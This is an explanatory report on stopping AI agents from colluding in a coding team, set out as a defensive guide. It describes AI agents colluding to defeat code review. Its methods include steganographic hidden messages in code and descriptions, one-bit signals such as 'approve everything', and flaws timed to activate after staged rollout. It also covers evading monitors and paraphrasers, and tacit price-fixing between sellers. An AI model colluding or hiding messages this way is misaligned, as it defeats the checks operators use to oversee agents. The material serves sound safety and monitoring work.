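An operator who cannot afford every domain needs to decide which conflicting pairs matter most. One way is to estimate how much loss separation would prevent for each pair:

loss avoided per month = (p₁ − p₂) × L

Here p₁ is the monthly chance of harmful collusion if the pair shares resources, p₂ is the chance if the pair is separated, and L is the damage it would do. Separation rarely brings p₂ to zero, because agents may have other ways to collude. If collusion between M and C1 would cost $400,000, and separating them would lower its monthly chance from 3% to 1%, separation would avoid an expected loss of $8,000 a month.

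Suppose the operator arrives at these figures for the six-agent team:

| Conflicting pairs | Loss avoided per pair each month |
|---|---|
| M–C1, M–C2 | $8,000 |
| M–D | $5,000 |
| C1–R1, C2–R2 | $4,000 |
| D–C1, D–C2 | $3,000 |
| M–R1, M–R2 | $2,000 |

Separating all nine conflicting pairs would avoid $39,000 a month. With only two domains, the best choice is {C1, C2} and {R1, R2, D, M}, which avoids $30,000 and leaves three conflicting pairs together. The assignment {M, C1, C2} and {R1, R2, D} leaves only two together, but they are the most harmful, so it avoids just $23,000.

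The operator can then compare the value of each additional domain with its cost. Moving the coders out of the common pool is worth up to $30,000 a month. At two agents per machine, this requires no extra machine, because the two coders fill one and the other four agents fill two, but the operator still has to pay for a second set of services. Putting M in a third domain avoids the remaining $9,000 and requires a fourth machine. If that domain costs $12,000 a month in total, it is not worth adding on these figures.

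The operator can find the price of machines in its bills and measure the loss of cache reuse by replaying old requests, but it has to estimate staff time. It often has to guess the damage from collusion and the value of lost cooperation. The two probabilities are the weakest inputs, because nobody knows how often agents in ordinary use would collude. Adding up the pairs may also overstate the benefit, since one incident could involve several pairs.

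It can help to calculate how much a domain would have to reduce the probability of an incident to justify its cost. If M's domain costs $12,000 a month and the incident it guards against would cost $400,000, the domain pays for itself when it lowers the monthly probability by more than three percentage points. The operator still has to judge whether a reduction that large is plausible, but doesn't need an exact estimate. Errors that affect every pair equally are less serious. Halving all the losses in the table, for example, wouldn't change the best pair of domains, though it could change how many domains are worth paying for.

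An operator with little money could give all three domains their own stores first, then buy separate GPUs, starting with the agents that can run their own code on a GPU. Separate storage and logins are much cheaper than separate GPUs. Agents have also used writable stores as message boards without being told to, while signalling through GPUs has so far required programs that people designed.

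## Collusion through permitted messages and paths outside the partition

C1 has to send its code to R1 for review, so the operator must leave that channel open however well it separates the agents' machines, storage and networks. C1 could hide a message to R1 in the code. The agents may also be able to exchange messages through systems the operator does not run, such as public websites.

### Hiding a message inside an ordinary one

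Steganography means hiding one message inside another that looks ordinary. For example, a prisoner whose mail is read by guards might agree with a friend that any mention of the weather means "wait". Encryption would not serve the same purpose, because the guards would see that the prisoner was hiding something.

C1 makes many free choices when it writes code and describes it, such as what to call things and what to mention first. If four names would do equally well, choosing one of them can convey two bits. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) estimates the room for hidden messages in ordinary text as proportional to

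n × H

where n is the number of tokens and H is the average uncertainty about the next token, given the legitimate task. The survey puts H at several bits for typical messages between agents. Even at two bits per token, a 500-token description of a code change would have room for about 1,000 hidden bits. This is a theoretical estimate, and agents that used every free choice might produce odd-looking text.

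Agents can also coordinate without hidden messages. The survey cites research in which agents colluded through statements that were each true and harmless on their own, so a tool that searches for hidden messages would find none.

### A formal account of secret collusion

Motwani and colleagues describe secret collusion as a hidden channel inside a permitted one. To use it, two agents need the same list of possible hidden messages, the same rule for turning each one into ordinary-looking text, and the same rule for reading it back. If the sender hides m and the receiver decodes m̂, the channel works when

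I(m; m̂) > 0

and a monitor that reads every message cannot tell that anything is hidden. I is mutual information, the same measure that Metere uses for residual capacity.

Agents can't openly negotiate a code on a monitored channel, but they don't have to if the code is common knowledge, meaning that each agent knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Two tourists who lose each other in Paris might both go to the Eiffel Tower without having agreed to. Game theorists call such an obvious choice a focal point, or Schelling point. Two copies of one model may share many focal points because they had the same training.

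Agents that share a secret key can in theory hide messages from statistical tests. Motwani and colleagues prove that a monitor that knew exactly what each agent knew could still detect hidden messages by checking whether that knowledge explained each message. In practice, nobody can list everything a model knows, because its knowledge is spread through its parameters.

In 2024, Motwani and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not use the advanced techniques, so ordinary monitoring would probably contain the risk. Later research is less reassuring. *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Rippin, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) found that agents with ordinary tools had the skill to build hidden channels, and that the main obstacle was getting two independent agents to settle on the same one. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues,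 2026) reported that some pairs of models, though told to keep a secret confidential, learned through repeated exchanges to pass it on in messages that a monitor approved. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) showed that an agent can reveal a private fact even when its messages have exactly the overall pattern that a monitor expects.

### Strategic confinement

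If an operator can't close a hidden channel, it can try to make the channel very small. Schroeder de Witt argues that this may not help much. The argument returns to Lampson's customer, the service she calls and the owner who receives the bill:

1. The customer cannot calculate the bill herself, because the service is too complicated. She can only check that the amount looks plausible, so the service can hide information in it. All she can guarantee is a limit on the leak, equal to the channel's capacity multiplied by the number of bills.
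2. The service and the owner are now agents that can reason, and they share knowledge about the world.
3. One short fact in the customer's file would do her far more damage than the rest, such as whether she is likely to default on a loan.
4. Both agents can work out which fact that is, and each can expect the other to do the same. They therefore settle on the question without exchanging anything.
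5. The bill only has to carry the answer, which takes one bit.

A customer who limits the leak to one bit may therefore suffer nearly as much harm as one who sets no limit. She would be safer with an ordinary program, which would not deliberately pick the most damaging bit in the file.

The security researchers Moskowitz and Kang had already pointed out in *Covert Channels* that capacity is an incomplete measure of danger, and they proposed a "small message criterion" to supplement it. Schroeder de Witt adds that agents can choose what to send using shared knowledge that their overseer may not have.

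According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on the leak supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The sender does not choose strategically what to leak.
- The agents lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on a damaging fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most damaging fact, which is the average number of bits needed to convey it.

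For a yes-or-no fact that is true with probability p, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is one bit if yes and no are equally likely, but only 0.08 bits if the answer is yes for one customer in a hundred, so the channel has to be smaller when yes answers are rarer.

Keeping the information the channel carries just below the fact's entropy is not enough, either. If a fact is equally likely to be true or false and the channel carries half a bit about it, the owner can still guess correctly 89% of the time. Elsewhere in the paper, Schroeder de Witt uses a stricter standard, requiring the channel to carry almost no information about the fact.

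### When harm is spread over many bits

The argument is much weaker when no single fact matters much. Suppose a thief wants a database of ten million bits, each worth the same. A leak of 1,000 bits then gives away 0.01% of the value, whichever bits the agents choose. The same goes for model weights. Schroeder de Witt accepts that ordinary limits on capacity work in such cases. Few databases are so uniform, though, and 1,000 bits would be enough to leak seven 128-bit passwords.

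A single bit can corrupt a hundred code reviews, without a separate signal for each, if C1 and R1 both understand it to mean "approve everything from now on". An operator therefore has to consider which plans the agents could choose between, as well as which facts they could reveal.

Mathematicians have found a limit on what a leak can be worth. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) measures a leak by comparing what the receiver can expect to gain before and after it:

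leakage = log₂ (expected gain after / expected gain before)

*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) cites the "miracle" theorem, under which leakage never exceeds a measure of the channel called its min-entropy capacity, whatever the receiver stands to gain. A channel with only two possible messages has a capacity of at most one bit, so it can at most double the receiver's expected gain. This is because the total gain is the sum of what the receiver gets when the message is A and what it gets when the message is B, and neither part can exceed what it would have gained without any message by taking the same action every time.

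This is reassuring if the receiver had almost no chance to begin with. One bit doubles a thief's chance of guessing a 128-bit password, which remains negligible. But the proof assumes that a wrong guess carries no penalty. Suppose one change in ten contains a flaw that C1 wants to get through, worth 10 points to C1 and R1 together. Approving any other change without a proper review loses them 5 points, because it risks exposure. If R1 approved everything blindly, they would lose an average of 3.5 points per change, so without a signal they are better off working honestly, which scores zero. A one-bit signal lets R1 skip the review only for the flawed changes, which makes collusion worthwhile, with an average gain of one point per change.

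### Fixed message formats

The operator can also restrict what permitted messages look like, when they arrive and how they are worded. These restrictions differ widely in how much they stop and how much useful communication they allow:

| Restriction | Tested by | What still got through | Effect on useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of 17 messages | Pandey and colleagues | Private bit guessed correctly 49.95% of the time (chance is 50%) | Same decisions, but no free text |
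| Removing invisible characters and similar variation | Metere | 39.8% of capacity on average | None that a reader would notice |
| Full set of text filters | Metere | Nothing from the tested methods | May alter or block legitimate messages |
| Rounding send times | Metere | About a fifth of the timing channel | Delays |
| Sending at a constant rate | Metere | Nothing measurable through timing | Delays |
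| Paraphrasing after agents have learned a code | Dineen and colleagues | Secret guessed correctly 45% of the time, down from 98.8% (chance is 25%) | Some facts changed |
| Paraphrasing from the first message | Dineen and colleagues | 75–87.5%, compared with 100% without paraphrasing | Some facts changed |

Pandey and colleagues had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, read an incident record and tell a receiver which of 16 routes to send it along. The record also contained a private bit irrelevant to the task. When the model could write freely, the receiver could recover this bit in all 8,192 test rounds. Routing accuracy was 98.60%, close to the 98.90% of an honest sender, so checking accuracy would have done little to reveal the leak.

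A separate program then replaced each message with a standard text for the route it named, or with "reject" if it named none. The receiver's decisions stayed the same in every comparison, but the sender could now signal only by naming a wrong route. If the private bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for every route, this means that

leak per message ≤ 2 × share of messages with the wrong route

If 1.4% of messages contain errors, the sender can leak at most 0.028 bits per message, even if it shares a secret key with the receiver. To leak more, it has to make more errors, so the operator can monitor the error rate.

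R1 needs to see real code, so the operator cannot reduce C1's submissions to 17 standard messages. The operator could use an automatic formatter, remove comments and standardise variable names. That would leave C1 fewer free choices, but it would also remove explanations that help a reviewer, and C1 could still choose how the program works.

A fixed format suits R1's reply better, since a verdict can be just "approve" or "reject". But if C1 has already persuaded R1 to pass a flaw, the format cannot prevent it, because "approve" is a valid message.

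### Filters, padding and regular delivery

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes building such restrictions into the operating system. Agents would send only structured messages, and a single gateway would check every field, pad messages to standard sizes and control when they leave.

Padding hides a message's exact length from an agent that can see only the traffic. If a message can have any length from 1 to 1,024 lines, its length can carry 10 bits. Padding every message to one of four standard sizes would reduce that to 2 bits. R1 can still tell the original length, because it opens the message and can see where the padding begins.

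Delivering messages at regular intervals hides their exact timing from the recipient. If the gateway passes on C1's submissions once an hour, R1 can't tell when in that hour C1 finished, but submissions wait half an hour on average. R1 can still see whether anything arrived, which lets C1 send up to one bit an hour, or 24 a day. The gateway could send filler when C1 has nothing to submit, but R1 would recognise it on opening.

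Metere's text filters remove variations that a reader would not notice, such as invisible characters and look-alike letters from other alphabets. Filters that would change the text more noticeably only record what they find by default, because they could also damage long blocks of code or carefully formatted tables. In this mode, four of the tested attacks still delivered their whole message, although the filters flagged every attempt. With all filters active, none of the tested attacks worked. But Metere wrote both the filters and the attacks, so the result does not cover attacks that an agent might invent.

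### Paraphrasing and fresh reviewers

A paraphraser is a model that rewrites each message in its own words before delivery. This destroys signals in the wording but keeps the meaning, so the sender can still signal by choosing what to say. Motwani and colleagues prove that even with ideal paraphrasing, the hidden capacity can be as high as the semantic entropy, the uncertainty about which meaning the sender will choose. For example, if C1 can truthfully begin its description with any of four points, and the paraphraser keeps them in order, C1 can send two hidden bits through its choice of the first point.

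Dineen and colleagues tested paraphrasing in a simulated security incident. One agent knew which of four network connections was malicious but had to keep this confidential while summarising a public report. The other read the summary and chose a connection to block. After 60 rounds, pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents chose correctly 98.8% of the time. If wrong guesses are spread evenly, each message then carried about 1.9 of the 2 bits needed to identify the connection. When the researchers then began paraphrasing the messages, this fell to about 0.14 bits.

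In three further games, the paraphraser rewrote every message from the start. The agents learned more slowly, but by the end each message carried roughly 0.8 to 1.3 bits. Three games are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that a paraphraser will look more effective than it is if it is tested only on a code that the agents developed without it.

Paraphrasing also made the summaries less accurate. For example, one rewrite described somebody actively reviewing the logs, when the original described the logs only as available. The risk is greater with program code, because a small change in meaning can create a bug.

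Replacing the receiver was more effective. When Dineen and colleagues gave the original messages to a receiver with no memory of earlier rounds, it chose correctly 26.2% of the time, close to the 25% expected by chance. An operator could start a new reviewer for each change, so that C1 could not rely on conventions it had learned with R1. But the new reviewer could still recognise conventions that both agents had learned in training. In one game with Claude Opus 5 as the sender, a receiver with no history still identified the connection in 13 of 16 tests.

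### Limiting what colluding agents can do

Schroeder de Witt concludes that operators should design systems so that any communication they fail to stop cannot cause unacceptable harm. The operator asks what C1 and R1 could do if they cooperated perfectly and restricts those actions, rather than asking how many bits C1 can send R1.

For example, an operator could release approved code to 1% of users before everyone else, and have a person review any change that affects passwords or payments. If a flaw that reached every user would cost $400,000, and the damage is proportional to the number of users affected, the first stage would limit the loss to $4,000. That limit holds however much C1 and R1 communicate, provided someone notices the flaw during the first stage. Colluding agents could write a flaw that stays inactive until every user has the new version. Staged releases also delay useful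 changes.

Better models make better monitors as well as better colluders, but Schroeder de Witt argues that colluders benefit more. A better monitor mainly helps find channels and reduce their capacity, which need not reduce the harm, while more capable agents get better at coordinating through a small channel. This argument is theoretical, with no measurements to support it. It also gives little weight to monitors that check results. For example, M might find a flaw in C1's code without detecting any message to R1.

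Some tests may stop working as agents improve. For example, an overseer can pose as a colluding agent to see whether others respond, but agents that authenticate their messages, as some did on OpenAI's package server in July, can recognise the impostor.

### Public websites

Isolation domains cover only what the operator controls. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, divides deployments into three tiers by who governs the agents. The last column of the table below applies these tiers to isolation.

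| Tier | Who governs the agents | What an operator can isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs them all | Every agent and shared resource it controls |
| Federated | Several organisations follow agreed rules | Its own agents, and others only by agreement |
| Open | No central authority | Only its own agents' contacts |

A deployment in the singular tier can still have paths to the outside. The OpenAI agents that met on a public wiki could have done so from separate domains, because they could all reach the same page.

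Blocking the internet is the surest remedy, but many tasks need information from it. Motwani and colleagues suggest allowing only trusted addresses whose integrity the operator can verify. Even a reliable encyclopaedia or code library, however, may let agents pass messages through comments, recent changes or download counts. It is safer to treat web pages like packages and give each domain its own copies in advance. The agents would then miss anything published later, which may be acceptable for a programming manual but not for a list of new security flaws.

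### People who carry messages

A developer in a hurry might paste C1's explanation of a change into R1's instructions and unknowingly pass on any signal it contained. The operator might have no record of this, because the text went through the developer's computer.

The intended recipient of a hidden message can also be a person. In a 2024 experiment by Motwani and colleagues, GPT-4 gave a user confidential investment information in disguised form once it had a code that the monitor supposedly did not know.

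The operator can include people when it checks for chains of shared resources, because anyone who passes text between C1 and R1 connects them as a shared disk would. To prevent this, different people could look after the two domains, or staff could give reviewers only the original task description and nothing an agent wrote. A small firm may have only one developer, though, and the operator cannot erase what she remembers when she moves from one domain to the other.

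### Outputs reused in training

Developers often train new models on the output of earlier ones. If C1's code and messages go into the training data for the model R1 later uses, C1 can influence its reviewer even if the two never run at the same time. No boundary between running agents would prevent this, because the influence is already in R1's parameters when it starts.

Filtering the data for suspicious content may not be enough. Dineen and colleagues cite *Language Models Transmit Behavioural Traits through Hidden Signals in Data* (Cloud and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). A trait passed on this way would be a general tendency rather than an instruction to approve one particular change, but a reviewer's tendency to be lenient with code in C1's style could be just as harmful.

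An operator that trains its own models could keep a contact list for each model as well as for each agent. A model's list would name every agent whose output had gone into its training data, and the operator would not use the model to review those agents. An operator that rents its models usually has to rely on the supplier's description of the data. Once C1's code is on a public website, any developer may collect it for training.

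### Agents run by other organisations

C1 might ask a software supplier's agent for help with a library, and R1 might later ask the same agent whether C1 used the library correctly. If the supplier's agent remembers its conversations, C1 can leave a message with it for R1. The operator can't inspect that agent's memory or put the agent in a domain, and may not know which other services the agent uses.

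Such links can easily arise by chance. If C1 and R1 each use five outside services, chosen at random from the same 50, there is a 42% chance that they share at least one. The operator can prevent this by giving each domain a separate list of permitted services. But two services with different names may run on the same supplier's servers, and the operator would have to ask to find out.

In a federated system, contracts can help by committing organisations to keep each customer's agents in separate sessions, preserve logs and allow inspections. But *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that no organisation can act across the whole system on its own, and that conflicting incentives create new kinds of failure. For example, a supplier that saves money by sharing a cache may have little reason to look for signals in it.

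In open environments there may be nobody to sign a contract with. The Gradient Institute expects controls there to depend on public infrastructure and collective action, such as common standards for identifying agents. An organisation could use black-box tests like Ghanem's to look for suspicious patterns in the traffic it can see, but no operator sees all of it. An operator that needs R1 to be independent can still bar it from contacting outside agents, but R1 will then have to review the code without their help.

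## Coordination that needs no communication

Suppose the operator has closed every path described so far. C1 and R1 run on separate machines, share no services and exchange only code and verdicts. They may still coordinate, because agents that reason alike can make the same choice without communicating. Two exam candidates in different buildings may likewise give the same wrong answer because they studied the same faulty textbook.

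### How isolated agents come to act alike

Matching behaviour can survive isolation for several reasons:

- The agents run on the same model or had similar training. If C1 misreads an ambiguous requirement, another copy of its model will probably misread it the same way.
- They have the same incentives. If the operator rewards both C1 and R1 for every change released, R1 gains by approving whatever C1 sends.
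- They received a common instruction before the operator separated them. A line in the project notes such as "small configuration changes are safe" suggests to C1 where a flaw would pass and to R1 where it need not look.
- They recognise the same focal point, an option that each expects the other to choose, as the lost tourists did with the Eiffel Tower.

An agent coordinates deliberately if it chooses an option because it expects the other agent to choose the same one. If this defeats a check, the agents have colluded, even though they did not communicate. If each agent would have made the same mistake without considering the other, their errors merely coincide and they have not colluded, but the flaw still gets past the check.

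Suppose C1 wants to hide a flaw in one of ten files, and R1 has time to inspect only nine. If both choose at random, R1 skips the flawed file 10% of the time. Now suppose one file is the obvious choice. Each agent picks it 80% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among the other nine:

chance of a match = 0.8² + 9 × (0.2 / 9)² ≈ 0.64

The flaw now escapes about 64% of the time. Knowing which file C1 chose doesn't help predict which one R1 chose, because each agent chooses independently with the same fixed habit. A tester measuring the mutual information between their choices would get zero, and no boundary between the agents could lower the 64%.

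The result is the same if neither agent intends it. C1 might make most of its mistakes in configuration files, and R1 might usually skip those files because they look dull. But if the agents have different habits, the chance of a match can fall below 10%. If they have different favourite files and each picks its own 80% of the time, the chance is about 4%.

### Errors that coincide

Shared errors also make agreement between agents weaker evidence that an answer is correct. Suppose two agents each answer 90% of ten-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong options, only 0.14% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If instead both are wrong on 5% of questions and give the same wrong answer in 97% of those cases, 5.4% of the answers they agree on are wrong, even though each agent is as accurate as before.

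Some real models overlap that closely. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two Llama models, one apparently built on the other, gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87%, although no public statement links the two. These pairs are extreme, but models generally overlapped more when they shared characteristics or were more accurate. An operator that upgrades both its coder and its reviewer may therefore get fewer errors from each, but more overlap among the errors that remain.

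The task itself can also cause a shared error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 multiple-choice questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six others, 36 of them did. In some cases, they agreed because the test question was flawed. Similarly, an unclear specification can mislead both a coder and its reviewer, even if they run on different models.

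### Guessing games between language models

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can match each other's choices without exchanging messages or seeing what the others chose. The study covered more than 20 models, and its main analysis used large versions of Llama and Qwen and two sizes of GPT-oss.

The 28 questions came from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One question listed five times in the week, such as Monday morning and Saturday night. Some players had to pick an option, some had to guess another player's choice, and some scored only if both players chose the same option. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three random orders. Changing the order reduced the effect of habits such as always taking the first option, but could not remove it.

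The score is the chance that two randomly drawn players chose the same option, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice scores about 1, and perfect matching on a five-option question scores 5. The table gives averages within each group of players.

| Players | Amsterdam, told to pick | Amsterdam, told to match | Nottingham, told to pick | Nottingham, told to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
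| People | 1.12 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| Llama models | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.21 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 2.14 |

People matched each other's answers much more often when they tried to, but the models gained little from trying because they already matched well when told only to pick. At least four-fifths of the models' advantage over random choice was present when they had no reason to coordinate, so it probably came more from shared habits than from reasoning about a partner. Models from the same family also matched better than mixed-family groups, which did clearly worse than people on the Nottingham questions.

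An option that is obvious to a model may not be obvious to a person watching it. People asked to choose among 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000 mostly chose 2000 when they had to guess another player's choice. Many models chose 1979, the only prime number. Longer reasoning did not reliably help the models match choices. GPT-oss-120B often reasoned at length and then chose the first option on the list.

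A shared instruction could have a large effect. When Aharon and colleagues told each model that it and its partner were both from Nottingham, the score on the times-of-week question reached 4.74, which means about 95% of pairs matched, nearly all on Saturday night.

Models could also coordinate when their interests partly conflicted. In another game, two players separately decided who should get each of several discs, and both lost points on any disc they disagreed about. When GPT-oss-120B was paired with people's recorded choices, the two players jointly earned about 61 points, compared with about 51 for two people. In all these games, though, the players were supposed to coordinate or had no reason not to, so the results are weak evidence of how willing a reviewer would be to defeat a check.

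### Markets with visible prices

Simulated markets test a more harmful kind of coordination. Sellers earn more if they all keep prices high, but each can gain for a while by undercutting the others. Economists compare the resulting prices with the competitive price, at which no seller can gain by changing its price alone, and the monopoly price, which a single owner of all the firms would charge.

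In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. They instructed each copy to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. The copies could not send messages, but they saw both firms' prices for the last 100 rounds. Across 42 runs with two versions of the instructions, the copies consistently settled on prices above the competitive level. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. Its average price was 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92.

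A visible price is a channel, since one agent sets it and the other reads it. Fish and colleagues found that an agent typically answered a rival's price cut with cuts of its own, which faded over several rounds. Agents also charged more after the researchers replaced the agents' notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. These sellers could not discuss a plan, unlike the agents in *Colosseum* that had a secret channel, but they could reward and punish each other through their prices.

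*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports similar behaviour among sellers that choose how much of each product to make. The sellers divided the market without being told to and without communicating directly. The price in such a market depends on total output, so a seller that sees the price can still learn something about its rival.

Only a seller's opening price is set before anyone has seen a price. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets of four sellers using inexpensive models from four developers. Sellers could charge anything from 0 to 5. All 220 Gemini sellers opened at exactly 3.00 and all 220 Claude sellers at exactly 2.50, although the models' answers included some randomness. Both prices were above the monopoly price of 2.05. The sellers had the same instructions and no contact, so those using the same model matched exactly without communicating.

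Matching prices did not always raise profits. In four of the twenty all-Gemini markets, the sellers kept their prices at 3.00, which drove away so many customers that each seller earned less than half the competitive profit.

### Different models and developers

Operators often hope that a reviewer from another developer will be independent of the coder. Lee tested mixed markets as well as markets with one model. After the opening round, the sellers saw all four prices for up to the last 20 rounds, but they could not exchange messages. Lee measured collusion as

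collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

so 0 is the competitive outcome and 1 is the monopoly outcome. All-Claude markets scored 0.79, all-Gemini markets 0.72, all-DeepSeek markets 0.24 and all-GPT markets −0.15. The mixed markets averaged 0.31 and the single-model markets 0.40, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Which models shared a market mattered more than whether the market mixed models. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers scored 0.92, higher than markets with only Gemini or only Claude sellers. Gemini set high opening prices, and both models soon stopped responding to most price cuts, so prices stayed high. Markets with one seller from each developer scored only 0.02. Even this result is only moderately strong, because it remained significant in just one of two tests after Lee corrected for multiple comparisons.

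*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied other differences between sellers based on DeepSeek-R1. The sellers coordinated without exchanging messages. The researchers controlled how much of its rivals' past prices each seller could see, and instructed "patient" sellers to care about long-run profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
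| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| One language model, one simple trial-and-error program | 2–8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

A different kind of algorithm disrupted collusion, but models of different sizes still colluded. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. This suggests that an operator who pairs a large model with a small one from the same family may gain little independence.

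Models from different developers can share habits because they learn from much of the same public text. That text includes economics textbooks that explain how sellers keep prices high. Fish and colleagues suggest that published material on price-fixing cases could make later models more inclined to do the same. Developers also use similar training methods, such as rewarding answers that people prefer. Some developers build on another company's model or train on its output, and their customers may not know this.

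An operator can measure how often a reviewer misses the flaws that C1 tends to leave, instead of judging the reviewer by its developer. Suppose reviewer A misses 10% of flaws in general but 60% of C1's, while reviewer B misses 15% in general and 20% of C1's. Reviewer B is the better check on C1, even if it comes from the same developer as C1.

### Different information and changing partners

In the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, unequal access to past prices cut the price increase from 22% to 7%. The result supports limiting what agents can see of each other, but it is weaker evidence about agents that already have no channel between them.

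Isolated agents can still receive their material in different forms. If R1 gets the files in a different order from C1, they no longer match by both choosing the first file. Shuffling does not help if the focal point is in the content, as with the prime number. If R1 worked from the customer's original request, it would not copy C1's mistakes, but it could still misread the request in the same way.

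*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* recommends rotating partners and replacing agents periodically. This should weaken arrangements that depend on future rewards or punishments, since an agent cannot punish a partner it never meets again. Keppo and colleagues found that two short-sighted sellers charged roughly the competitive price, which indirectly supports this reasoning. But when Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 to prefer earlier profits to later ones, its average price hardly changed, at 1.685 compared with 1.689.

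Rotation does much less to prevent coordination through focal points. The players in the guessing games had no history together, and neither did Lee's Gemini sellers, which opened at the same price.

### Incentives and outcome checks

Telling agents not to collude may achieve little. *Institutional AI* (2026) compared three arrangements in simulated markets, with 90 runs of each, and graded the outcomes in tiers that rise with the level of collusion. The average tier was 3.10 with no rule, 3.02 with a rule in the agents' instructions, and 1.82 with external enforcement. Lee notes that the study included pairs of models from different developers, which colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

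Penalties can reduce collusion without proof of intent. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* describes an experiment by Chica and colleagues (2024) that penalised simple learning programs for charging more than the market average. Collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. The paper also proposes rewarding the first agent to report collusion, but agents that behave alike because of common habits may have no agreement to report.

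In the six-agent team, the operator could reward R1 for finding real flaws instead of for changes released. That would remove an incentive R1 shares with C1, but the two could still miss the same flaws. None of these guessing and market experiments tested such a change in a team where one agent reviews another's work.

Outcome checks address both problems because they test the work rather than whether the agents agreed. The operator can plant known flaws in code and count how many R1 misses. To look for deliberate coordination, the operator can give the same code to another copy of R1's model that gains nothing from approval. If both copies miss the same flaws, a shared blind spot is the more likely explanation. If only R1 approves them, its incentives are worth investigating. The comparison is imperfect, since a copy might approve a flaw out of habit or because it guesses what the other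 would do.

The choice of measure matters too. In Lee's all-GPT markets, the average price was 2.62, well above the monopoly price, and the sellers had driven customers away. Profits were below the competitive level, which could be mistaken for fierce competition if only profits were measured. A software team that counts only the flaws its reviewer reports could make a similar mistake, because good code and a poor reviewer both produce a low count.

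An outcome check also needs an independent source for the right answer, because a third copy of the model may base its tests on the same misreading. For the most important functions, a person could work out the expected results from the customer's request before any agent writes code.
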